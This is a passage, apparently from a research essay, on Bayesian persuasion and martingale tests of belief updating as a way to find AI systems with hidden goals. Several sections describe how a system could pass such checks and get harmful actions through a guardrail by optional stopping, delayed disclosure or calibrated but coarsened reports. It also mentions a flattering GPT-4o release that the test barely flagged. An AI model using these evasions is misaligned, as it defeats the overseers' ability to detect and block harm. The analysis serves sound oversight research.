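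The stopping rule can change the spread, however. Suppose the evidence arrives in small steps, and the prosecutor ends the hearing when the judge's belief reaches either 0.5, where she convicts, or 0.05, where he gives up. If x is the chance of ending at 0.5, the theorem requires

0.5x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.3

so x = 0.25/0.45, or about 56%. Had the hearing continued until the truth was clear, she would have convicted only 30%.

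Half of the people convicted are guilty, so by Bayes' rule the chance of conviction is 0.556 × 0.5/0.3 = 93% for a guilty defendant and 0.556 × 0.5/0.7 = 40% for an innocent one. The less readily the prosecutor gives up, the closer his overall conviction rate gets to the 60% he could achieve by designing the evidence.

| Belief at which he gives up | Hearings that reach 0.5 | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted |
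|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33.3% | 55.6% | 23.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 35.7% |
| 0.05 | 55.6% | 92.6% | 39.7% |
| 0.01 | 59.2% | 98.6% | 42.3% |
| He never gives up | 60.0% | 100% | 42.9% |

In every row, the judge is right about 70 defendants in 100, which is how well she would do with no hearing at all.

The steps must be small because a large one can carry the belief past the limit. If each answer points the right way 60% of the time, it multiplies or divides the odds of guilt by 1.5. The belief then jumps from below 0.5 to 0.59, or from above 0.05 to 0.036, and the chance of conviction falls from 56% to about 48%, although the average belief is still exactly 0.3.

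The judge's beliefs also remain calibrated. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, proves in a very general setting that Bayesian posteriors stay calibrated under optional stopping.

### Influence without private knowledge

In *Influence through ignorance*, Brocas and Carrillo (2007) studied this kind of power. In their model, a leader can gather evidence for free, but everyone sees each piece as soon as he does. When he stops, someone with different preferences makes a decision. A 2005 working version, *A Theory of Influence*, gives the examples of a chair who decides when to end a debate and call a vote, a president who chooses the date of an election, and a newspaper that decides whether to keep its reporters in a foreign country.

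The leader benefits even though he never knows more than the person he is influencing. If the prior is 0.5 and the decision-maker needs a belief of two thirds to take the action he wants, he gets that action half of the time even when the facts are against it. When each piece of evidence moves the belief only slightly, more accurate evidence brings the belief to one of its limits sooner but doesn't change this figure.

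Brocas and Carrillo also allow for a compromise. Suppose a committee hires a candidate permanently if it is at least 60% sure that the candidate is good, offers a one-year contract if it is between 30% and 60% sure, and rejects the candidate below 30%. The chair wants a permanent hire whatever the candidate's quality, but prefers a one-year contract to a rejection. If the committee's belief falls to 30%, he can end the discussion and accept the contract, or continue and hope the belief rises to 60%. The chance that it reaches 60% before the committee becomes certain that the candidate is bad is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. He should therefore continue only if the contract is worth less than half as much to him as a permanent hire.

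The prosecutor's influence shrinks if the judge can investigate independently. Suppose she considers investigating one tenth as bad as a wrong verdict. If he stopped at 0.5, she would investigate, because convicting would carry a 50% risk of error. To prevent that, he has to continue until her belief reaches 0.9, which happens in at most 0.3/0.9 = 33% of cases. She never investigates, but because she could, he loses about nine tenths of his gain over full disclosure. USC, where both economists worked, reported that competition between sources of information also weakens the effect and can eliminate it.

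An AI system could use the same power by testing proposed actions before they reach the guardrail from the previous section, publishing each result immediately, and stopping when the probability of harm falls just below the threshold of 0.2. If each test moves the estimate only slightly, but enough tests would settle almost every case, the system gets about 87.5% of actions through, as the persuader in the earlier example did. The persuader needed to know which actions were harmful, but this system gets the same result without knowing, so searching it for concealed knowledge would find nothing.

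It also doesn't need to commit to a rule in advance. Morris and Strack (2019) point out in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information* that someone who reconsiders at every step will still want to continue between the two limits and stop at either one.

### What stopping can achieve with two states and with more

Morris and Strack model evidence as a continuous stream of noisy measurements whose average depends on the state. They show that with two states, choosing when to stop is enough to produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, although reaching complete certainty would take forever.

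The three-message spread from the previous section shows how this works. It had posteriors of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, with frequencies of 50%, 40% and 10%, and a prior of 0.3. To produce it by stopping alone:

1. Start at 0.3 and continue until the belief reaches 0.1 or 0.5. Each happens half of the time. Stop if it reaches 0.1.
2. If it reaches 0.5, continue until it hits 0.4 or 0.9, then stop. From 0.5, the chance of hitting 0.9 first is 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

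This gives the planned frequencies. The belief may pass through 0.4 during the first step, but that does not trigger a stop. A spread with more values takes more steps of the same kind.

Time is the main constraint. Morris and Strack show that all stopping rules that produce the same spread of beliefs take the same time on average, which depends on how far the spread moves the odds towards the truth. If each answer at a hearing points the right way 55% of the time, a prosecutor who gives up when belief in guilt falls to 0.05 needs about 42 answers on average. Waiting until it falls to 0.01 takes about 75 answers and raises his conviction rate only from 56% to 59%. A persuader that pays for its evidence, or has a deadline, may have to settle for less than the maximum.

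With more than two states, a stopping rule can't produce every Bayes-plausible spread. Suppose a drug's effect could be −1 (harmful), 0 (neutral) or +1 (helpful), and evidence arrives as a stream whose average equals the effect. Write Z for the running total of the measurements and t for the time elapsed, and choose units in which the noise has a variance of 1. For any two possible effects a and b, Bayes' rule gives

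log[P(a)/P(b)] = log of the prior ratio + (a − b) × (Z − t(a + b)/2)

The posterior therefore depends on only two numbers, Z and t. Describing a belief about n states takes n − 1 numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. With four or more states, that is at least three numbers, so Z and t cannot produce most posteriors.

Three states are enough to restrict which beliefs a stopping rule can produce. For the drug, the formula implies that P(+1) × P(−1)/P(0)² equals its starting value multiplied by e^(−t). If all three effects are equally likely at first, this ratio starts at 1 and can only fall. A belief of 45% harmful, 10% neutral and 45% helpful has a ratio of about 20, so no stopping rule can produce it. Measurements that average close to +1 suggest a helpful drug and ones that average close to −1 a harmful one, but no average favours both over neutral. A sender who designs messages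 could produce such a belief by announcing that the drug probably has an effect without revealing whether it helps or harms.

This gives a tester who asks about many outcomes at once something extra to check. Add a fourth possible effect, +2, and make all four equally likely at first. Whenever the evidence stops, the formula requires

P(+2) × P(0)³ = P(+1)³ × P(−1)

Suppose a system reports only that the drug isn't neutral. The correct posterior is then zero for neutral and one third for each of the other effects. The left side of the equation is 0 and the right side is 1/81, so the tester knows the listener received something other than the raw stream. Each listener's beliefs could still pass the martingale test on all four outcomes.

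The check has two serious limits. First, the tester has to know how the evidence would behave in every state, which is realistic for a standardised drug trial but much less so for an open-ended question put to an AI system. Second, a persuader that only chooses when to stop will always satisfy the equation, so the check can rule out certain kinds of message design but can't show whether the stopping rule served a goal. The equation does leave such a persuader with fewer spreads of beliefs to choose from when more than two states matter to the listener.

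### The best time to deliver news

A persuader that already has the news can also delay it. In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) studies someone who privately watches a changing situation and sends messages about it over time. In the main example, a worker stops to check his email once he thinks a message is likely enough to be waiting. His employer wants him to keep working and controls the beep that announces new mail.

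Suppose emails arrive at random, one an hour on average, and a worker checks once he is more than 50% sure one has arrived. The formulas in Ely's online appendix give the average time he works before checking.

| Policy | Average time before he checks |
|---|---|
| Never beep | 42 minutes |
| Beep as soon as an email arrives | 60 minutes |
| Beep at once, but only for a random share of emails (best share) | 70 minutes |
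| Beep 42 minutes after an email arrives | 102 minutes |

Without a beep, the worker's belief takes 42 minutes to climb to 50%. The delayed beep doesn't change this climb, since no beep could have come yet. After that, silence rules out any email more than 42 minutes old, but there is still exactly a 50% chance that one came in the last 42 minutes. His belief therefore stays at 50% until he hears a beep, and he works an average of 42 minutes longer than he would with an immediate beep. Ely proves that the delayed beep is optimal and that, while the belief is below the threshold, silence is the only optimal policy.

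Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, reach a similar conclusion about an adviser who earns a fee whenever a client invests. With two states, the adviser does best by making investment as likely as possible at each date and revealing no more than that requires. When the client is already willing to invest, the adviser reveals nothing. With three states, the adviser sometimes does better by giving up some investment today to save information for later.

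*Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) shows that an adviser who wants a decision put off does best by promising to disclose everything later, which gives the decision-maker a reason to wait. Without a binding commitment, the promise is believable only if the adviser's bias is small.

A martingale test needs care in these examples because the facts change over time. The worker's belief that mail is waiting climbs predictably from 0 to 50%, and would do so even if nobody were trying to influence him. Renault and colleagues therefore separate the belief just before a message from the belief just after it. Only the change from the first to the second has to average zero, and silence counts as a message if a beep was possible. A tester can avoid the problem by asking about a fixed time, such as whether an email had arrived by noon. The employer would pass either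 version of the test.

### Stopping early and withholding results

The employer knows that an email has arrived and keeps quiet about it, whereas the prosecutor who ends a hearing doesn't know what the next witness would have said. Brocas and Carrillo emphasise this difference. If nobody has looked further, stopping reveals nothing about the facts, because the person who stopped knew only what everyone else knew. If someone has looked and kept the result back, their silence is evidence, and how a listener should interpret it is a separate question.

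*Too much information?* (2008), a news report on their work, illustrates the first case with a drug company that must publish every study it runs. If early trials find no short-term side effects, the company can release the drug without running follow-up trials and still comply fully with the disclosure rule. It would break the rule if it ran those trials and hid the results.

*Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) models a sender between these extremes, who learns about a product gradually and decides how much to pass on as she goes.

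The distinction matters for the martingale test because the optional stopping theorem assumes that whoever stops can't see ahead. Suppose the prosecutor has already interviewed every witness in private and knows how the whole hearing would unfold. He can then end it at the exact moment when the judge's belief is at its highest. If the evidence would eventually settle the case, her belief reaches a level x at some point in a share 0.3/x of hearings, for any x from 0.3 to 1. The average peak is therefore

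0.3 + 0.3 × ln(1/0.3) ≈ 0.66

A judge who took the testimony at face value would end with an average belief of 0.66, more than double the true rate of guilt. Her belief would never end lower than it started, so a tester would need only a few cases to notice. A judge who knew the strategy behind the testimony would allow for it, and her beliefs would again average 0.3.

A complete log of the tests an AI system has run would reveal any results it withheld, but would show nothing wrong if the system simply stopped early. The log is less informative when the system can predict how the remaining tests would turn out. Such a system could report every test it ran and still stop because it expects bad news. Its decision to stop would then depend on private knowledge, as the employer's silence does, but its log would look the same as that of a system that knew no more than the log's readers.

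## What a pass or a failure on the test shows

A complete log would not reveal whether a system stopped because it expected bad news, and neither would checking the recorded beliefs for patterns other than average drift. A tester could check, for example, whether beliefs that have just risen tend to rise again, or whether high beliefs tend to creep higher. The martingale property rules out all such patterns in a rational listener's beliefs, even when the messages come from a persuader.

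### Many tests from one property

At any moment, a rational listener's expected change in belief is zero, whatever has happened so far. A tester can therefore multiply each change by any number worked out from the earlier beliefs, and the products must still average zero. If π_t is the belief at time t and f is the rule that produces the number, then

E[ f(π_0, ..., π_t) × (π_{t+1} − π_t) ] = 0

Economists call f an instrument. Given any particular history, f is a fixed number and the expected change is zero, so the expected product of f and the change is also zero. The average over all histories is therefore zero. An instrument can also use other facts the listener knew before the change, such as the subject of the question.

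| Instrument | Pattern it detects |
|---|---|
| The number 1 | Beliefs drift in one direction |
| The current belief | High beliefs change differently from low ones |
| The previous change | Changes tend to continue or to reverse |
| Twice the current belief, minus 1 | Beliefs tend to move towards 0.5 or away from it |

The prosecutor who spread his investigation over three hearings passes with any of these. The first hearing raises the judge's belief in guilt by 0.033 for 900 of the 1,000 defendants, but at the second hearing her belief about those 900 doesn't change on average. Her belief about the other 100, whom the first hearing cleared, stays at zero. The previous change therefore doesn't help predict the next one.

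A statistical test therefore flags a persuader only by chance, at the false-alarm rate the tester chose. Collecting more cases makes the crude reporter from the first section (a drift of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3) easier to catch, but not the persuader.

| Cases | Chance of flagging the crude reporter | Chance of flagging a persuader |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 38% | 5% |
| 71 | 80% | 5% |
| 95 | 90% | 5% |
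| 200 | 99.7% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 5% |

Trying more instruments doesn't help either. Someone who ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of flagging a persuader at least once, and the same chance of flagging an honest system.

The 5% figure assumes a reasonably large sample. If a tester looks at only ten defendants after the first hearing, there is a 35% chance that none of them were cleared, in which case all ten changes are exactly +0.033. In a standard test, ten identical increases would count as overwhelming evidence of drift. Small samples can therefore produce many false alarms when most changes are small increases and a few are large decreases.

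### How much beliefs should move

The last instrument in the first table comes from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019). The idea is that a rational person whose beliefs swing a lot must, on average, be learning a lot. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is the current belief, so it is highest at 0.5 and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

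They give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will land heads. The belief starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to zero, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100% after the second, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, to zero.

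The equality follows from the martingale property by algebra. If a belief changes from π to π′, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

The right-hand side is a change in belief multiplied by an instrument, so its average must be zero. The prosecutor also passes this test. Over his three hearings, the judge's average movement is 0.06, which equals the fall in her average uncertainty from 0.21 to 0.15.

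Because the instrument is zero at a belief of 0.5, the test can't detect errors in updates that start there. Augenblick and Rabin point out that it would accept someone who always moved from 0.5 to 0.75. It can also miss the crude reporter. A drift of +0.1 produces an excess movement of 0.04 on programs with a 0.3 prior of being harmless and −0.04 on programs with a 0.7 prior, so a tester who pooled equal numbers of both would measure an average of zero.

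Average drift is a better statistic for finding a push towards one answer, but the tester needs some idea of the system's goal to know which answer that is. If half the questions ask whether a program is harmless and half ask whether it is harmful, a system that favours release will push the first set of answers up and the second set down. These drifts can cancel in the average unless the tester reverses one set first.

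In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, which test worked better depended on the error. In samples of 100 belief histories, their test had a 63% chance of catching people who gave each piece of evidence 85% of its proper weight, compared with 8% for the simple drift test. When people updated correctly but started at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the drift test caught the error 52% of the time, compared with 6% for Augenblick and Rabin's test.

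The method works for probabilities, but it doesn't work for forecasts of quantities without more information. A belief that repeatedly jumps between 0.01 and 0.99 is almost certainly irrational, but a forecast of a company's profit that does the same might be reasonable if there is a small chance of an enormous gain or loss. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if the tester knows nothing about the range of possible outcomes, there could be a Bayesian who was very likely to produce any given sequence of forecasts.

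Augenblick and Rabin also applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell. This excess movement was fairly stable among the more active forecasters, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two halves of the year. Reporting errors could explain the result only if they had a standard deviation of about 0.13 for beliefs near 0.5, which they consider implausibly large. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, and nothing in the study suggests that the forecasters were trying to influence anyone.

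### Three systems that all pass

The prosecutor's signal can be compared with two simpler policies, full disclosure and complete silence. The prior probability of guilt is again 0.3, and the judge convicts if her belief in guilt reaches 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between her final belief and the truth (1 for guilt, 0 for innocence), so lower is better.

| | Full disclosure | Silence | Persuader |
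|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief in guilt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average movement | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Average uncertainty reduction | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Calibrated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defendants convicted | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 100% | 70% | 70% |

All three pass, although one of them produces twice as many convictions as the facts justify. The Brier scores differ, but they can't identify the persuader. Movement and the Brier score add up to 0.21 in every column, because for calibrated beliefs the uncertainty that the messages don't remove remains as error. The score therefore shows how much the judge learned, but not why she didn't learn more. An honest laboratory whose best test wrongly incriminates three in seven innocent people would produce exactly the same column as the persuader.

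Ranking systems by Brier score would also favour the persuader over silence, even though the judge reaches the right verdict equally often with either.

Augenblick and Rabin knew that their test accepts people who ignore a signal or can't tell two signals apart. They consider this an advantage in some settings, because a reasonable person can miss evidence. A persuader sends the listener the same signal in different cases, so the listener's beliefs look like those of someone who can't tell the cases apart, and the test accepts them too.

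### Comparing beliefs with outcomes

A tester who eventually learns the truth has more evidence, but may not be able to match each belief to its outcome. Economists have this problem when one survey records what people expect to earn and another records what people earned. D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2020) showed in *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* that two such sets of data are compatible with rational expectations if and only if the outcomes are a mean-preserving spread of the beliefs, which means that the outcomes have the same average as the beliefs and are at least as dispersed.

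The dispersion condition can change the result. In data on American workers' earnings, a comparison of averages showed no significant bias, but the full test rejected rational expectations at the 1% level.

For yes-or-no questions, however, the full test reduces to a comparison of averages. Among sets of numbers between 0 and 1 with a given average, those containing only 0s and 1s are the most spread out, so any set of probabilities with the same average as the outcomes passes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, and a system assigns a probability of 1 to 300 innocent people and 0 to everyone else. The system passes because its average probability, 0.3, matches the share of defendants who are guilty, even though it is wrong about 600 defendants, including every guilty one.

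Matching beliefs to outcomes would expose that system, because none of the people it rated as certainly guilty are guilty. It wouldn't expose a persuader, because a persuader's messages are calibrated. A persuader would also pass the unmatched test on questions with more than two possible answers, since calibrated forecasts are never more dispersed than the outcomes they predict.

Sometimes a tester sees only what people decide. Deb and Renou (2021) study people who all receive the same information about a series of cases and act when their shared belief passes a personal threshold. In the simplest version, the only impossible pattern is disagreement in both directions. For example, if two employers read the same applications and each applies the same threshold to every applicant, the first can't invite only Anna while the second invites only Ben. If people may have private information, any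 pattern of decisions is possible. A persuader that sends everyone the same true messages would never cause disagreement in both directions among rational readers.

### Forecasters who know nothing

Calibration can be even weaker evidence than these examples suggest. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can produce rain forecasts that become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

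The method relies on randomness. In a simple version, the forecaster records how often it has rained after each forecast. They look for two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained more than 40% of the time after the lower one and less than 50% of the time after the higher one. They then pick between the two at random, with carefully chosen odds. Rain tends to correct the record for the higher forecast, and a dry day the record for the lower one. No pattern of weather can prevent this, because the weather can't depend on the random choice.

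*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), by Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni, extended the idea to tests that rarely reject a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and that judge forecasters only on the forecasts they made as events unfolded. An ignorant forecaster who knows how such a test works can pass it with high probability, again by randomising.

Some tests can't be passed by ignorant forecasters, but they require forecasts about what would follow from events that haven't happened. An AI system can easily provide these. For example, before any patient takes the medical test, a tester can ask the Predictor for the probability of disease given a positive result and given a negative one. Such questions make ignorance harder to hide, but a persuader isn't ignorant, and it can answer them all consistently as long as its answers follow from the same coarsened information.

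### How much a pass should reassure

Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks a system has a 60% chance of being honest, a 20% chance of being a crude reporter and a 20% chance of being a persuader. The test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so an honest system passes 95% of the time. A persuader also passes 95% of the time, and a crude reporter passes 10% of the time.

The chance of a pass is 0.57 + 0.02 + 0.19 = 0.78. Dividing each term by 0.78 gives the updated probabilities, and the same calculation works for a failure.

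| | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Crude reporter | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Persuader | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Any goal | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

A pass lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 0.40 to 0.27. The entire drop comes from the crude reporter becoming less likely. The persuader becomes more likely, but so does an honest system, which remains exactly three times as likely as the persuader. Even if the test caught every crude reporter, a pass would leave the chance of a hidden goal at about 0.25.

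How reassuring a pass is depends mostly on how the developer divides that initial 40%.

| Crude reporter before | Persuader before | Any goal before | Any goal after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The first row may be about right for a system too simple to plan its disclosures, and the test is a useful screen for such a system. The last row fits a system that could work out the prosecutor's strategy. That strategy takes only a few lines of arithmetic, so a developer would need a reason other than its difficulty to expect a capable system with a goal to pursue it crudely.

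### Failures that need no goal

On these numbers, a failure is much more informative than a pass, and raises the chance of a hidden goal from 0.40 to 0.86. This depends on honest systems failing only 5% of the time, which is true if they update their beliefs perfectly, but people and many well-made algorithms don't.

Fangraphs, a baseball website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play from how similar situations turned out in earlier seasons. Augenblick and Rabin found that, over 11,753 games, these estimates showed about 7% less movement than uncertainty reduction, so they failed the test by a small but statistically clear margin.

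Augenblick and Rabin suggest that baseball may have changed since those earlier seasons. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90% of their games but now win all of them, the algorithm still reports 90%, and the belief then always rises to 100%. That rise adds only 0.01 of movement but removes 0.09 of uncertainty.

An algorithm can also fail in the opposite direction, by forgetting. For example, a team might win every game in which it leads 2–0 but only 75% of all games in which it leads 2–1. A forecast based only on the current score drops from 100% to 75% when the other side scores, even though the earlier 2–0 lead means the team is certain to win. The forecasts are calibrated, because each is right on average for its score, but a 100% forecast should never fall. The drop and recovery add movement without reducing uncertainty. An AI system that loses track of the beginning of a long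 conversation could fail in the same way.

If the tester is measuring readers' beliefs, the readers' mistakes also affect the result. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths about a question with two equally likely answers. People overreacted to evidence that was right less than 60% of the time and underreacted to evidence that was right more than two thirds of the time. They treated the weakest evidence as twice as strong as it was. Sports betting and stock options markets showed a similar pattern.

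Errors like these would cause an honest system to fail. Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.3 and receives a report from a source that is right 51% of the time, but the reader assumes it is right 52% of the time. The reader's belief moves about 24% more than uncertainty falls, a slightly larger excess than the geopolitical forecasters showed. The belief also drifts upwards by 0.0001 on average, because the reader overreacts most to evidence against what they already think. Detecting a drift that small would take over 100,000 reports, but it would add up over many weak reports in a row.

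### How language models do on the test

The largest set of martingale measurements on language models, published by He and colleagues in December 2025, covered GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and two Llama 4 models. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and paper acceptance decisions at a machine-learning conference. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, with no special instructions, instructions to doubt its first opinion, or instructions to defend it.

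A Martingale Score of 0.10 means that if two questions have starting probabilities 0.5 apart, the gap grows by 0.05 on average at each step of reasoning. The results are for step-by-step reasoning, and the averages and counts are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Questions | Average score | Lowest and highest | Significantly different from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 0.002 to 0.090 | 15 of 18 |
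| Reddit debates | 0.10 | 0.050 to 0.146 | 18 of 18 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.06 | −0.149 to 0.103 | 17 of 18 |

50 of the 54 combinations failed. Asking a model to doubt its first opinion lowered the average only slightly, from 0.072 to 0.067. Debates produced fewer clear failures, 15 out of 54. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the group trained specifically to reason at length, was the least entrenched.

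He et al. found that when models forecast events by step-by-step reasoning, a score of zero went with forecasts slightly better than always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 went with slightly worse ones. They found no such link with accuracy when models predicted whether a conference would accept a paper, possibly because the conference's decisions are noisy.

It is less clear whose beliefs the test measured. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave its own probability after each step. Its ratings correlated fairly well with those of other models and two people (0.72 to 0.88). But a second model that is too easily swayed by one-sided reasoning would also produce a positive score, so some of the entrenchment may be its own rather than the first model's.

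The study also includes an accidental test of whether the score picks up something like a goal. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. He et al. tested it before the withdrawal. Without special instructions, it scored 0.070 on the Reddit questions, while the version used in their main experiments scored 0.067. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and there was no user to flatter, but the score gave little sign that anything was wrong.

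Newer models have failed in the opposite direction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, from September 2026, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing successive batches of chemistry and biology experiments. All five overreacted to new results on every dataset where the researchers measured beliefs. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. Replacing the chemistry with meaningless labels didn't change this.

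Those researchers first corrected for noise in the measured beliefs. In their simulation of a perfect Bayesian, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the uncorrected excess movement was 0.024. They corrected the slope by using the belief from one step earlier as the instrument, because its measurement error is unrelated to the errors in the next change. The corrected slope was 0.002, close enough to zero to be chance. Such noise lowers slopes, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and it may have hidden part of the effect.

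Other experiments used questions where it is hard to imagine any goal. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a language model saw 40 numbers from a random series and predicted the next two changes. When it revised a forecast upwards, the forecast tended to be too high. This error appeared in all six versions of the task and was strongest when shocks to the series faded quickly, as in an earlier experiment with people. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made nearly rational short-term forecasts on similar series but showed human-like biases in longer-term ones.

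Changing the prompt can turn a failure into a near pass without changing the model or any goal it might have. Kim and colleagues found that the drift over a model's first five answers largely disappeared when they put five of its independently generated answers into the prompt.

Failure rates like these change the developer's calculation considerably. Suppose ordinary reasoning errors make half of honest systems and half of persuaders fail, while crude reporters still fail 90% of the time. The chance of a failure is then 0.30 (honest systems) + 0.18 (crude reporters) + 0.10 (persuaders) = 0.58, and a failure raises the chance of a goal only from 0.40 to 0.48. If nearly every system fails, as in the step-by-step results above, a failure is almost no evidence of a goal.

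The failure rate relevant to a search for hidden goals is hard to estimate from this work, because most of it measures entrenchment or overreaction, neither of which favours a particular answer. An honest model could be badly entrenched and still have an average drift of zero if its high beliefs rose as much as its low ones fell.

When a tester finds a drift in one direction, asking the question both ways is an easy first check. A model that tends to say yes will raise its probability that a program is harmless and, when asked the opposite question, its probability that the program is harmful. A model that favours release will raise the first probability and lower the second. An honest model trained mostly on harmless programs will do the same because, like the doctor who moved to a new clinic, it is working from the wrong base rate.

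## What the evasion needs in order to be exact

The splitting result assumes that the listener's prior is right, so a listener with the wrong prior can fail the martingale test even when the system is honest. It also assumes that the listener knows the rule that produces the messages, that the system keeps to that rule after seeing the facts, and that only one listener's beliefs matter. It further assumes that a message can't change the fact it describes, though some predictions can. If one of these assumptions fails, the test might detect a persuader.

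### When the listener misreads silence

Suppose a system has accurate data on whether each defendant is guilty and reports only the guilty ones. Its reports are never false. With a prior of 0.3, it makes a report in 30% of cases, and the judge's belief in guilt rises to 1. If she treats the absence of a report as uninformative, her belief stays at 0.3 in the other 70%. Her average final belief is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. About 19 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a drift that large, by the formula used for the crude reporter.

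A judge who knows the rule treats silence as proof of innocence. Her belief in guilt then drops to 0, which keeps her average belief at exactly 0.3. She also reaches the right verdict every time, so the system gains nothing by staying silent.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that this kind of reasoning can force a sender to reveal everything. Economists call this result unravelling. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, restate it for a seller who knows the quality of a product. In a simple example, quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The seller can prove the quality or say nothing, and the buyer orders more the higher she expects it to be. If every seller said nothing, she would expect 2.5, so sellers with quality 3 or 4 would do better to prove it. Silence would then mean 1 or 2, an average of 1.5, so the seller with quality 2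 would prove it too. Only the seller with quality 1 would stay silent, so the buyer could infer the quality in every case.

Unravelling depends on the buyer responding to every small improvement in her beliefs. Titova and Zhang point out that unravelling can stop early if she only decides whether to buy. A seller with quality 4 then loses nothing by being vague, as long as the buyer still buys. A guardrail that can only allow or block an action is like this buyer.

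The argument also depends on the listener knowing that the sender has something to reveal. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies senders who are sometimes uninformed and can't prove it. Suppose the system learns the truth about 80% of defendants, at random, and still speaks only when it knows that someone is guilty. Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and it names 240 of them. It says nothing about the other 760, of whom 60 are guilty, so the correct probability of guilt after silence is 60/760, or 7.9%. The judge has to know how often the system is informed to calculate this.

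| How the judge treats silence | Belief after silence | Average final belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Assumes the system is informed half of the time | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Assumes it is informed 80% of the time (correct) | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Assumes it is always informed | 0 | 0.24 |

In the last row, the judge's beliefs drift towards innocence, although the system's goal is conviction. A tester who inferred the goal from the direction of the drift would wrongly conclude that it was acquittal.

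### Messages that are already probabilities

Few users of an AI system know its disclosure rule, so the persuader's evasion might seem fragile. But a forecasting system can send calibrated probabilities instead of words such as "guilty". For any such report r,

P(claim is true | the report is r) = r

A listener who adopts the number therefore holds the correct belief given the report. They can do this without knowing which cases the system merged to produce the number, as long as they trust that the system's numbers are calibrated, and a good track record is a reason to trust that.

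Herings, Karos and Kerman (2023), in *Belief inducibility and informativeness*, call such signals language-independent. Each message is a belief, and the sender uses it just often enough in each state to make that belief correct. They prove that a sender who can produce a given spread of beliefs can do so with a signal of this kind. Their listeners know the signal, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's do, but the equation above doesn't use that knowledge. For example, the guardrail's code has no information about how the system arrives at its estimates, and the persuader still gets 87.5% of actions through.

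Calibrated reports aren't enough to pass the martingale test if the system can decline to answer. A system that reports 1 for every guilty defendant and declines to comment on the rest has a perfect record, because everyone it rates at 1 is guilty. But readers who keep their prior of 0.3 when it declines still end up at an average of 0.51. The martingale test detects this shift if the tester includes the declined questions, whereas comparing forecasts with outcomes would miss it. Requiring a number for every question would prevent the system from doing this.

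The numbers must also be calibrated given whatever else the listener knows. Suppose that half of the guardrail's 1,000 proposed actions are payments, and that 250 of the payments are harmful but only 50 of the other actions are. The operator knows these rates and so starts at 0.5 for payments and 0.1 for the rest. If the persuader picks its 175 harmful actions at random from all 300 harmful ones, the reports are still calibrated overall, but an operator who adopted them would end at an average of 0.37 for payments and 0.23 for other actions. The two drifts cancel in the overall average, but a tester who looked at payments separately would see a drift of −0.13.

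A more careful persuader could calibrate its reports within each group. The 500 actions that aren't payments have a 0.1 probability of harm, which is already below the threshold, so it would pass them all, including the 50 harmful ones. It could also pass the 250 harmless payments and 62 of the harmful ones. Dividing the cases more finely doesn't expose a careful persuader, but in this example it reduces the number of harmful actions that get through from about 175 to 112.

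### When the system can depart from its rule

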